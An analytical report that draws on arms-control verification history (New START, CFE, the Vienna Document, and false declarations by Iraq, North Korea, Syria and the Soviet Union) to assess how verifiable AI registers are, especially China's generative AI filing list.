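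Counting rules can more than double a total. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, counted a fixed number of warheads for each missile of a given type, however many it carried. In July 2009 the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads under those rules, while the Pentagon's own figure was below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Both figures were honest, but they were counted differently. An analyst's total for China's algorithm list also depends on whether Baidu's ERNIE model is counted twice, but China and its rivals have no agreed rule for correcting the double count.

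### What each side declared

Each government had to hand over a full set of data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and update all of it every six months. In between, it had to report most changes within five days. Changes in the number of warheads on a missile were an exception, so those figures could be months old by the time an inspection team arrived and received new ones.

The two governments sent these reports through offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, using numbered forms that the U.S. Department of Defense has published. Format Number 9, for example, is the notice that a solid-fuelled missile is about to leave its factory.

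Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner applied the identifier using its own technology and could never change the identifier. If a missile was stored in a launch canister, the same identifier went on the missile's first stage and the canister. Once the missile was deployed, the identifier also went on or near the launcher. START I had required identifiers only for missiles on mobile launchers. The U.S. Department of State's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines them as production numbers that never repeat.

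Identifiers matter because a bare count is easy to fake. If Russia had declared only that it had ten missiles at each of two bases, it could have shown inspectors the same ten missiles twice. With identifiers, inspectors who found a missile that was listed at a different location, or not listed at all, would have known there was an error or a violation.

The public saw much less than the rival government did. Either government could publish the overall totals, but both had to agree before either could release identifiers, coordinates or site diagrams. With AI registers, a foreign government usually sees only what the public sees.

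### One missile, from factory to inspection

Suppose Russia builds a solid-fuelled missile for a mobile launcher at its Votkinsk factory and marks it with the invented number 4172.

1. At least 48 hours before the missile leaves the factory, Russia tells the United States its type, its number and the factory's coordinates. American satellites can then watch for it. The missile falls under the treaty as soon as it leaves.
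2. Russia reports its arrival at a base. The journey between declared sites may take no more than 30 days.
3. A crew loads the missile onto a launcher, and Russia reports within five days that 4172 is deployed.
4. Later, the United States gives 32 hours' notice that inspectors are coming to Russia, without saying where they will go. They name the base within four hours of landing. Russia then has one hour to stop anyone there from moving missiles, or anything large enough to hide one, and from working on the warheads.
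5. At the base, Russian escorts tell the inspectors in writing how many warheads each deployed missile carries. Only then do the inspectors choose a missile. They pick 4172, which Russia says has four warheads.
6. The Russians put covers over the warheads to hide their design. The inspectors read the missile's number and count the covered shapes. If Russia says that one of the objects isn't nuclear, they can check it with a radiation detector.

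The inspectors can also look inside one shelter that Russia has declared empty.

Russia has to declare how many warheads each missile carries before it knows which one the inspectors will choose. If missile 4172 secretly carried a fifth warhead, Russia could declare five and admit its earlier figure was out of date, or declare four and hope the Americans picked another missile. It couldn't remove the extra warhead in time without breaking the freeze.

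Satellites cover much of what the inspectors cannot. They are among the "national technical means" of verification, a state's own tools for watching another from outside. Each side promised not to blind, jam or destroy the satellites that the other used to verify the treaty, and not to hide missiles in ways that would impede this monitoring, though ordinary shelters at missile bases were still allowed. Satellites also helped to confirm that missiles had been eliminated. A state that destroyed a missile but left its motor casing intact had to cut or crush the casing and normally leave it in the open for 60 days.

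To keep a secret missile, Russia would have had to get it out of the factory unnoticed and then keep it away from every declared base, depot and repair plant. That might have been possible, but mobile missiles need long-term support, which only a maintenance facility can provide, according to the American analysis. Russia would therefore have had to hide a maintenance facility as well.

### The record, and the end of the treaty

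The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that each side used all 18 of its inspections for 2011 and that the total number of notifications passed 2,300 in 2012. At 18 inspections a year each, the two governments could have carried out up to 324 in the nine years before the pandemic.

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them, but they continued to exchange data. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that Russia declared 1,474 deployed warheads as of 1 March 2022, 76 below the limit. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications, though it said it would still respect the limits. It demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms-control talks. The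 Washington Times (2023) reported that the United States stopped sending most of its own notifications on 1 June.

American estimates then became vaguer. In January 2025 the State Department said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the department was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the United States identified the possible excess through national technical means, without inspections. National technical means could apparently rule out a large violation but not a small one, which may be enough for a government that worries only about militarily significant cheating.

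In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, but without verification. The United States did not formally respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six months later the two governments were not holding talks on a replacement, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026).

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has little reason to accept limits, because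 it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each.

Russia's stated reasons for leaving the data exchange were mostly about Ukraine and had little to do with how well the exchange worked. Designers of an AI exchange should probably expect something similar, because good procedures can expose a false declaration but can't keep a government in the exchange after relations collapse.

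### Tanks and troops in Europe

Two European agreements applied similar methods to conventional forces. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which NATO and the Soviet bloc signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. The Vienna Document doesn't limit the size of armed forces, so it is closer to what states might accept for AI. It is politically but not legally binding on its 57 participants.

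Participants in the Vienna Document are supposed to tell each other by 15 December each year how their forces are organised, how many troops they have and what major weapons they hold. They also share their defence plans. A state that misses the date is expected to explain why and say when its data will arrive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. The rules mainly cover ground forces.

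The document provides for two kinds of check:

- In an evaluation visit, foreign officers go to a declared unit and compare it with the December data. A state must accept roughly one visit a year for every 60 units it has, with a minimum of one and a maximum of 15.
- In an inspection, they examine a chosen area, whether or not the host has declared any units there. A state need not accept more than three a year.

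A host country has to accept only three inspections a year in total, so if three countries have inspected Poland by March, a fourth has no right to inspect it until the following year.

States must also announce large exercises in advance. They have lowered the threshold from 25,000 troops in the Helsinki Final Act to 13,000 in 1986 and 9,000 in 1992. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, a state could request an inspection only if it doubted that another was complying. Since 1994 it has not needed to express any doubt, so it can request an inspection without accusing the other state.

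The CFE Treaty had its own yearly data exchange and many more inspections than the Vienna Document. Its members carried out about 5,700 inspections between July 1992 and 1999, according to Czempiel's *Ten Years of Verification* (2003). Under the Vienna Document, Western states made only 23 inspections and 66 evaluation visits in 1996. By Czempiel's count, checks under the two agreements together fell from 1,481 in 1994 to 1,072 in 1996.

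Czempiel reports that inspections generally confirmed what states had declared. His information came from the German military centre that carries out Germany's inspections, and the centre had some reason to present its work as a success. Inspectors also could not enter some conflict areas in the Caucasus and Moldova, and Western governments disputed some of the Soviet Union's early CFE figures. Still, the number of visits makes it unlikely that false declarations were common at the sites inspectors could reach.

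The number of exercises that states had to announce also fell after 1994. Czempiel attributes this partly to cost, which led armies to replace large exercises with simulations and smaller exercises below the notification threshold. A drop in notifications could therefore mean that armies were training less or that they were training in smaller groups. AI laws that apply above a threshold, such as California's 10²⁶ operations, could produce the same ambiguity.

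Neither agreement now works between Russia and the West. Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it too. Russia stopped applying the Vienna Document for good in March 2022, just after it invaded Ukraine, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). The exchange has survived mainly among states that have less to fear from each other. Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the document only in part. Most other participants still carry out inspections and visits, but Russian opposition has kept them from updating the document since 2016.

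### How much 18 inspections can catch

A few inspections can test a long list reasonably well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state declares 100 sites and gives false figures for five of them. Inspectors visit 18 different sites, chosen at random. The chance that the first visit misses all five false entries is 95/100, the chance that the second also misses is 94/99, and so on. The chance that all 18 visits miss is

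(95/100) × (94/99) × … × (78/83) ≈ 36%.

The inspectors therefore have about a 64% chance of visiting at least one misdeclared site. The chance would be 18% if only one site were misdeclared and about 99% if 20 were. If the same five entries stayed false for three years and the inspectors drew a new sample each year, their chance of visiting at least one would rise to 95%.

But inspectors can visit a misdeclared site without noticing the error. On a New START inspection of a missile base, they normally counted the warheads on only one deployed missile. If each of the five misdeclared sites had ten missiles, only one of which carried an extra warhead, the chance of finding any of the extra warheads in a year would fall from 64% to about 9%. Random inspections are much better at catching widespread cheating than a few isolated cases.

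Fewer visits are also less likely to catch a false declaration. A state with 300 army units would receive about five evaluation visits a year under the Vienna Document. If it had misdeclared 15 of those units, the same 5% as before, visitors would have only a 23% chance of going to at least one of them.

Inspectors can't find a site missing from the list by visiting declared sites, however many they visit. They would need other evidence, such as a satellite image or a defector's account, to know where to look. Even then, New START let American inspectors look for undeclared missiles only inside declared sites and some former ones, so they had no right to enter a site that Russia had never declared. The American government would have had to keep watching from outside or raise the matter in the treaty's joint commission. The Vienna Document's area inspections are more useful here, because a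 state can choose an area where it suspects another has undeclared troops.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI register. China listed 1,245 filed generative AI services at the end of October 2026. If 5% of the entries were false, a random sample of 18 would have about a 60% chance of including at least one false entry. That is almost the same as for the list of 100 sites, because the length of the list makes little difference. A foreign analyst also has no quota and could download several hundred of the apps, but would still learn little from them about how officials tested them.

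### What AI registers have and lack

The treaties depended on several features, only some of which AI registers share.

| Feature | What it did | AI registers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions | Let both sides count the same things | Lack: each government writes its own |
| Regular updates | Gave each figure a date | Have in part: China publishes every two months, but apparently never subtracts closed services |
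| Unique identifiers | Stopped a state from showing one item as two | Have in part: a Chinese filing number identifies a service, not a version of its model |
| Notice of changes | Told the rival when and where to look | Mostly lack: California requires a report when a large developer releases a new frontier model |
| Inspections chosen by the rival | Put every declared site at risk of a check | Have only for products that outsiders can use |
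| Non-interference | Protected observation from outside | Lack: no government has promised rivals access to its apps or websites |
| Protection of secrets | Let inspectors count warheads without seeing their design | Lack: governments hide sensitive fields from rivals altogether |
| Joint commission | Gave complaints somewhere to go | Lack |

The treaties also capped some exemptions. Under New START, inspectors could not examine test bombers, but each side could have no more than ten. The military exemptions from AI registers have no such cap, so a rival can't estimate how much they leave out.

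Agreed rules and a joint commission could fill several of these gaps, but they could not supply an object to count. A missile is in one place at a time and a satellite might detect it being moved, whereas a model's weights are a file that an engineer can copy with no visible sign outside the building.

A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file, could serve as a model's identifier. If a developer declared the hash of the model it had tested, an inspector with access to the weights could confirm that a data centre was running exactly that model. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, so the inspector couldn't tell a slightly altered copy from a new model by the hash alone. Identical copies would all have the same hash, so the inspector couldn't use it to count them.

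Rivals could instead count the chips and data centres that run the models. START I took a similar approach to warheads, which are small and easy to hide. It counted launchers and assumed a standard number of warheads for each. An AI agreement could assume that the owner of a data centre used all its chips to train one model. This would overstate what most data centres were doing, as START I overstated the number of American warheads. It could also miss a capable model trained with unusually little computing power.

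New START did not limit warheads in storage, and stored model weights are likewise harmless until someone runs them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load stored weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, but would need many months to add warheads across its submarine fleet. But a data centre could load a stored model the same day, so declarations every six months would be far too infrequent.

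States could also declare events. A developer might give notice before it starts a very large training run, much as Russia gave notice before a missile left Votkinsk. If the run occupied thousands of chips for weeks, a rival could look for signs of it, such as a data centre's power use. It would be much harder to see when the developer finished training and began using the model internally.

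## When declarations were false or incomplete

A government can mislead a rival through its declarations in at least four ways. It can state something untrue (falsehood), leave out something it had to declare (omission), move something into a category that the rules don't cover (reclassification), or decline to answer (refusal). Governments often combine them.

### Soviet tanks join the navy

On 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the CFE Treaty, 22 governments exchanged military data in Vienna. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks west of the Urals, the area the treaty covered. It had 41,580 there in July 1988. American officials told President Bush that the new figures might omit between 20,000 and 40,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other items, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

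Most of the missing equipment had gone elsewhere. The Soviet army had sent thousands of tanks east of the Urals, where the treaty gave inspectors no rights, and had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 others. The move east was legal because nobody had signed the treaty yet, and the Soviet foreign minister had given Washington the figures in a letter the month before the signing. According to FAS, American intelligence reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000–3,000 items in January 1991, so the first estimate had been about ten times too large.

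A smaller group of weapons caused more trouble. The Soviet Union had transferred three army divisions to its naval infantry, created a naval coastal defence force with 813 existing tanks, and given 1,791 armoured vehicles to the forces that operated its nuclear missiles. Moscow argued that the treaty did not cover these forces. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* puts the number of items the Soviet Union failed to count at over 6,000.

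The Soviet data books showed the transfers, so other governments could discover them without spies. Those governments objected within weeks, and the United States refused to ratify the treaty. Secretary of State James Baker told his Soviet counterpart, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count the naval equipment towards its limits and to make equivalent cuts. It also promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks east of the Urals in a way that satellites could confirm.

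A state could reclassify an AI model more easily, by transferring it from a company to a military laboratory. The model's public register entry, if it had one, would not show where the model had gone.

### North Korea's plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. It said it had separated plutonium from damaged reactor fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams, compared with the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

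Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant with cloths and had the dust analysed. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, gradually turns into americium. About 5% of it has changed after one year and about 9% after two. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the existing americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the separation took place. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date, but they gave at least three.

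The plant's waste did not match the declared plutonium either, and American satellite photographs showed two sites nearby where North Korea seemed to have hidden more waste. The IAEA asked to inspect both in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors needed only a few months to show that the declaration was false, but without access to the waste they couldn't determine how much plutonium North Korea had.

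### Iraq's "full, final and complete" disclosures

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. Iraq admitted having chemical weapons that April but denied having biological weapons and concealed its efforts to enrich uranium for a bomb.

Iraq's denial of its nuclear work lasted less than three months. A defector described the enrichment equipment, satellite images showed Iraqis moving it, and in June inspectors photographed it on lorries while Iraqi guards fired into the air.

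Iraq denied having a biological weapons program for more than four years. Inspectors asked foreign suppliers about their sales and learned that Iraq had bought nearly 40 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq's hospitals used only a small fraction of that, and the government could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin but denied putting them into weapons.

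The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq withdrew the "full, final and complete" disclosure it had submitted days earlier, admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and led inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm. It submitted new versions of the disclosure in 1996 and 1997, but the inspectors found gaps in those too.

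By 2002 Iraq had made it very hard for anyone to believe a true declaration. In the summer of 1991 it had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons without inspectors present and with few records to prove it. In December 2002 it declared to the UN, in nearly 12,000 pages, that it had no such weapons left. That central claim was correct, but the US and British governments treated it as another lie.

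### Syria's undeclared bombs

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 1,300 tons of chemical weapons, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*, and 26 related locations. The declared chemicals left the country in 2014 and were destroyed, which was a gain even if Syria was hiding more.

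The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, never accepted that Syria's declaration was complete. Its staff listed 26 gaps and inconsistencies and had resolved only seven by March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The government's use of sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 also contradicted its claim to have given up all its chemical weapons. In 2020 the OPCW's members gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. It did not comply, and in 2021 they suspended some of its rights under the convention.

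Inspectors found the missing weapons only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026, more than twelve years after the original declaration, inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. Syria added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August. In early November its inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment from the programme (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

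Syria's chemical weapons declaration is probably still incomplete, even though the government now wants to help. The OPCW has information about more than 100 further locations that may have been involved in the program. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders have disappeared, and the Syrian army is investigating. Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts his country will ever produce a fully accurate declaration. A gap in a declaration may therefore mean a government is hiding something or doesn't know what its predecessors did.

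Exposure also doesn't convince everyone. At the UN Security Council, Russia's delegate responded to the discovery by saying the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself".

### Biological weapons returns

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual declarations since 1987. The declarations now cover high-security laboratories, defence research, disease outbreaks, vaccine factories, relevant laws and any past weapons programmes.

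Nobody inspects what the returns describe. In 2001, governments abandoned negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the convention, which still had no formal verification in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A working group is due to meet again on 7 December. Most delegations broadly support its draft, but Iran and Russia have raised objections, and the group operates by consensus.

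The official who runs the exchange told members in August 2025 that the returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", according to a United Nations (2025) transcript. He presumably meant "declaration" in the stricter sense of a statement that inspectors may check.

Participation is rising from a low level. A record 113 states filed returns in 2024. By 12 September 2025, the 189 members had submitted 108 returns for that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025.

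A missing return is weak evidence of a secret programme. Some national officials told the support unit that they lacked staff or had no legal power to demand information from other parts of their government. An AI ministry compiling a national declaration could have the same difficulty getting information from its defence ministry.

A false return might also go unnoticed. About 65% of the 2025 returns were open only to other member states, which limits what independent researchers can check. Officials who have access often don't read them either. When the support unit surveyed about 60 participants at a workshop for the national officials who deal with the convention, only 7% said they regularly read other countries' returns, and 59% said they hardly or never did. Shearer, Potter and colleagues also point to a lack of analysis and to doubts about whether the returns are accurate and complete.

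The worst known omission came from the Soviet Union, which helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its first returns, in the late 1980s, did not reveal the programme. The West learned much of the truth when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in 1989, about two years after the first exchange of returns and 14 years after the convention took effect. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the convention itself failed to detect the violation.

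Russia's 1992 return admitted that a Soviet offensive biological weapons programme had lasted until March of that year, but it gave few details and denied that the Soviet Union had stockpiled such weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme who defected later that year, described factories prepared to make anthrax by the tonne. The US State Department has complained for years that Russia's returns do not show what became of the programme. A government can evidently admit the most embarrassing fact, that a programme existed, and still avoid the questions that follow from it.

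### Russia's silence in February 2022

The Vienna Document lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity. The other state has 48 hours to reply. If the answer doesn't remove the concern, the first state can call a meeting, which other participants may attend.

Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022 to ask about the Russian troops near its borders. Russia did not reply and did not attend the meeting Ukraine then requested. In public, Russian officials said the troops were exercising on Russian territory and denied planning an attack. Russia invaded on 24 February.

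The refusal concealed very little. Commercial satellites had photographed the camps, and American officials estimated the force at up to 190,000 people, more than twenty times the threshold for announcing an exercise. An honest answer would still have been valuable, because satellites couldn't show what Russia's leaders had decided.

Russia had agreed in advance to answer such questions, which made its silence more suspicious, but observers could not predict an invasion from the silence alone. The Arms Control Association notes that several states had also tried to use the procedure over a Russian build-up in April 2021, and no invasion had followed. The main difference by February 2022 was the other evidence, such as field hospitals and American intelligence about Russia's plans.

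### Why inspectors believed South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That autumn it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. The inventory did not mention the bombs, and the safeguards agreement did not require it to, since they no longer existed. Some foreign officials suspected that the country was hiding material.

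In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear bombs, and his government let IAEA inspectors go wherever they wanted, within reason. The inspectors studied years of operating records from the plant that had enriched the uranium, calculated how much it could have produced, and compared the result with the declared inventory. They also questioned people who had worked on the bombs and watched engineers disable the shafts for underground nuclear tests. By September 1993 the IAEA had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

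South Africa and Iraq had both destroyed weapons before inspectors could see them. South Africa had also destroyed many of its weapon designs and policy papers, but it had kept its production records, so inspectors could check its declared total without seeing the bombs. It also had no history of lying to inspectors, and its government no longer wanted the weapons. A state still competing with a rival would find it much harder to be this open.

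### What exposed the false declarations

| Declaration | How it misled | What exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet conventional forces, 1990 | Reclassification | The declaration itself | Weeks |
| North Korean plutonium, 1992 | Falsehood | Samples, then satellites | Months |
| Iraqi biological weapons, 1991 | Falsehood | Suppliers' records, then a defector | Over four years |
| Soviet biological returns, from 1987 | Omission | A defector | About two years |
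| Syrian chemical weapons, 2013 | Omission | Inconsistencies, then a change of government | Doubts from 2014; weapons found after more than 12 years |
| Russian troops near Ukraine, 2022 | Refusal | A missed deadline; satellites had already shown the troops | 48 hours |

Reclassification and refusal came to light quickly because other governments could see them happening. The Soviet Union had to publicly defend classifying tanks as naval, and other governments knew when Russia's 48-hour deadline had passed. Falsehoods and omissions took longer to discover, especially when the hidden work took place in ordinary-looking laboratories. Satellites were most useful for detecting large objects, such as the lorries carrying Iraq's enrichment equipment. They revealed much less about the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes, whose factories could pass for civilian ones.

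One piece of evidence was seldom enough. Iraq's missing growth media proved only that Iraq had bought something it couldn't explain, and it conceded the rest after Kamel defected. But defectors may exaggerate to please their hosts, and before the 2003 invasion some Iraqi exiles described weapons that did not exist. Inspectors could test a defector's story only if they also had access to places, people or records.

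The table also leaves out any false declaration that nobody has exposed yet, so the real average time to exposure is probably longer than these cases suggest.

AI training leaves less physical evidence than plutonium production does. If a developer trains a model three times and declares only one run, inspectors have no equivalent of americium to sample. They might instead use records kept by others, such as chip suppliers' invoices, or talk to willing employees.

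### Whether a bad declaration is better than none

Even a false declaration can be useful to a rival, because it commits the declaring state to a claim that others can later disprove. North Korea said that it had separated plutonium once, so inspectors needed only two samples with different dates to show that the declaration was wrong. If it had declared nothing, the same samples would have revealed some plutonium work but no lie. The IAEA would then have had more trouble justifying to other governments its demand to see the waste sites.

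A declaration can also outlast the government that made it. The OPCW holds that Syria's obligations remain valid whatever government is in power, so Assad's successors inherited his declaration and the 19 questions still open about it. Inspectors could therefore correct an existing list instead of starting again.

Even an honest state can benefit from filling in the forms. Preparing a biological weapons return can help a government carry out its own duties under the treaty, as CBW Events observes, because the work requires finding out which laboratories the country has.

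A declaration can create false confidence, and some members of the Biological Weapons Convention see voluntary transparency as a distraction from developing real verification. Proving that a state lied may also change nothing. North Korea responded to such proof by threatening to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The benefit also depends on what the declaration claims. Inspectors could disprove Iraq's claim that it had no biological weapons. But a rival that found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese chatbot would not have shown that the chatbot's register entry was false, because the entry contains no statement about safety.

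## Testing an AI register for omissions

A foreign analyst can look for gaps in China's list of generative AI services using only public material. The five steps below start with the easiest. They can turn up missing entries and official figures that don't mean what they seem to, but they can't prove that the list is complete.

### Step one: add up the totals

Each of the CAC's running totals equals the previous one plus the new entries. For the first half of 2026, the sum is

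748 + 48 + 72 + 120 = 988.

The totals are consistent in the same way from the start of 2025 to the end of October 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 services for the end of 2024, and MLex reported 446 additions during 2025, which brings the total to 748.

The CAC's totals for the generative AI list add up exactly for 22 months, and it has apparently subtracted no closed services, which is suspicious for a list of live products. Under the rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider that closes a service has 20 working days to cancel its filing, as Pi and colleagues note. If 10% of the services on the generative AI list closed each year, about 53 of the original 302 would have gone by the end of October 2026.

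In its latest announcement, the CAC said 1,245 services had "cumulatively" completed filing, which also suggests that the list is a historical record. To check, the analyst could try to open the 64 services that completed filing before 2024 and see whether any have closed but remain listed.

Arithmetic catches only clumsy omissions. If the CAC left a service out of both the list and the total, the sums would still work.

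### Step two: compare local notices and old copies

Provincial and city offices publish their own notices, which an analyst can compare with the national list. Beijing had 325 filed services by 28 October 2026, according to Jingbao Net's *Beijing Adds Six Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). The national total three days later was 1,245, so about 26% of the entries should be Beijing's. Matching individual filing numbers is better than comparing totals, because two lists of the same length can contain different services.

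Comparing figures from different dates can falsely suggest omissions. In January 2026, Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put the city's share of the country's filed models at 30%. Its breakdown adds up to 201 models, which is 27% of the 748 that the CAC had counted at the end of December. The article also put Beijing's share of filings and registrations combined at 35%, but 348 out of 1,183 is 29%. Both percentages would be right if the national totals were about 670 and 990, so someone probably divided new local figures by old national ones.

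Registered applications, which run on a model someone else has filed, raise the same problem. Beijing had 246 of them on 18 September, according to Jiemian News's *Beijing Adds 51 Registered Generative AI Services* (2026), and 352 on 19 November, according to Yicai's *Beijing Adds 106 Registered Generative AI Services* (2026). The national figures stop at 31 October, so they may not include all 106 new applications. An analyst who finds some missing should wait for the next national notice before concluding that they were omitted.

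Old copies of a register can reveal deletions. The CAC's November notice links to a page that seems to date from April 2024, so the agency may be updating one page instead of posting a new one each time. If so, it could delete an entry without anyone noticing, unless somebody had saved the earlier version. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, by the consultancy Trivium China, describes collecting all the records from the CAC's older list of algorithms into a single spreadsheet. If an entry in a saved copy like this is missing from the current files, the company may have closed the service, or the CAC may have corrected an error or withdrawn the filing. The company's own announcements may show which.

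### Step three: estimate coverage from an independent sample

The first two steps compare official records with each other. To find services that no office has recorded, the analyst needs a source that the register's keepers didn't compile.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the analyst picks 200 generative AI apps at random from Chinese app stores and finds 120 of them on the June 2026 list of 988. Coverage is then 120 ÷ 200 = 60%, and the estimated total is

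988 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1,650 services,

of which about 660 are not on the list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a later catch has marks. With a sample of 200, chance alone could put the true coverage anywhere between about 53% and 67%, and the total between about 1,480 and 1,860.

A biased sample can cause far larger errors than chance. Unlisted services are less likely than listed ones to turn up in a sample from Chinese app stores, which violates the method's assumption that both are equally likely to appear. Pi and colleagues report that some stores now require an algorithm registration number before they accept a new app. According to the CAC's summary of its 2026 campaign, Huawei added a special check on generative AI filings to its store that year.

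Suppose China had 2,000 services, 988 of them listed, and the stores kept out three-quarters of the other 1,012. The analyst could then find only 253 unlisted services. The register would appear to cover 80% of services, and the analyst would estimate a total of about 1,240, missing some 760. A larger sample from the same stores would make this estimate look more precise without correcting it. A second sample from other sources would help, for example from advertisements, company websites and the mini-programs that run inside other apps.

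The sample and the list must also cover the same kind of thing. A travel app that runs on a filed model belongs on a local list of registered applications, so its absence from the national list does not break any rule. If 50 of the 80 missing apps in the example were on local lists, only 30 of the 200 sampled apps would look like violations.

Models cause more confusion than apps. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) gives that count as of July 2025. The CAC's latest total at the time was 439 filed services, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules* (2025). That suggests 29% coverage, but the percentage is almost meaningless because the larger figure counts released models, many of which may never have become a public service in China. One filing can also cover several models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*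 explains that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 come under a single entry. Adaptations, however, can raise the number of filings, and 109 of the 201 filed models that Beijing reported in January were adaptations of models already on the list.

### Step four: compare the list with enforcement

Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the CAC planned to check whether large models had met registration requirements, among many other things, in its 2026 campaign against misuse of AI. According to the CAC's summary, it dealt with more than 14,000 products in the first phase, including websites, apps and AI agents.

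At the end of June, China had 1,586 filed services and registered applications. Comparing this with the 14,000 does not show that the lists cover about a tenth of the market, because the two numbers measure different things.

The campaign counted much smaller items. A single platform may host thousands of agents, programs that users set up to carry out tasks, and all of them may run on one filed model. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that Shanghai took down about 2,700 agents during a similar campaign in 2025. It mentions only 82 large models and 87 applications, apparently those that had completed the official procedures.

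The 14,000 products broke various rules. The first phase targeted missing filings, weak content filters and missing labels on AI-generated material, among other things. An app with a valid filing can still be cited for other violations. In May 2025 a Chinese cybersecurity centre cited 35 apps for collecting personal data illegally, including the popular chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, as summarised in OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025).

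The CAC's verb is also ambiguous, since *chuzhi* means roughly "dealt with" and could cover anything from an order to add a label to a permanent ban. The English summary in MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) uses the narrower "removed".

Comparing campaigns doesn't help much either. CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) gives the figure for roughly the first two months of the 2025 campaign. The fourfold rise to 2026 could reflect more violations, more inspectors or a longer period. The second phase in 2026 turned to harmful content. According to OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written summary, the authorities removed or penalised 2,400 apps, but those apps may all have had filings.

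The campaign still suggests that the list had gaps, because the CAC probably wouldn't have targeted missing filings if it thought every service had complied. The total of filed services also didn't fall, even though the campaign was against thousands of products, so either no filed service lost its filing or the CAC doesn't subtract those that do.

Names would be more useful than totals. If a local office announced that it had taken down a particular chatbot because it had no filing, the analyst could check whether the chatbot was missing from the list at the time and whether it appeared later.

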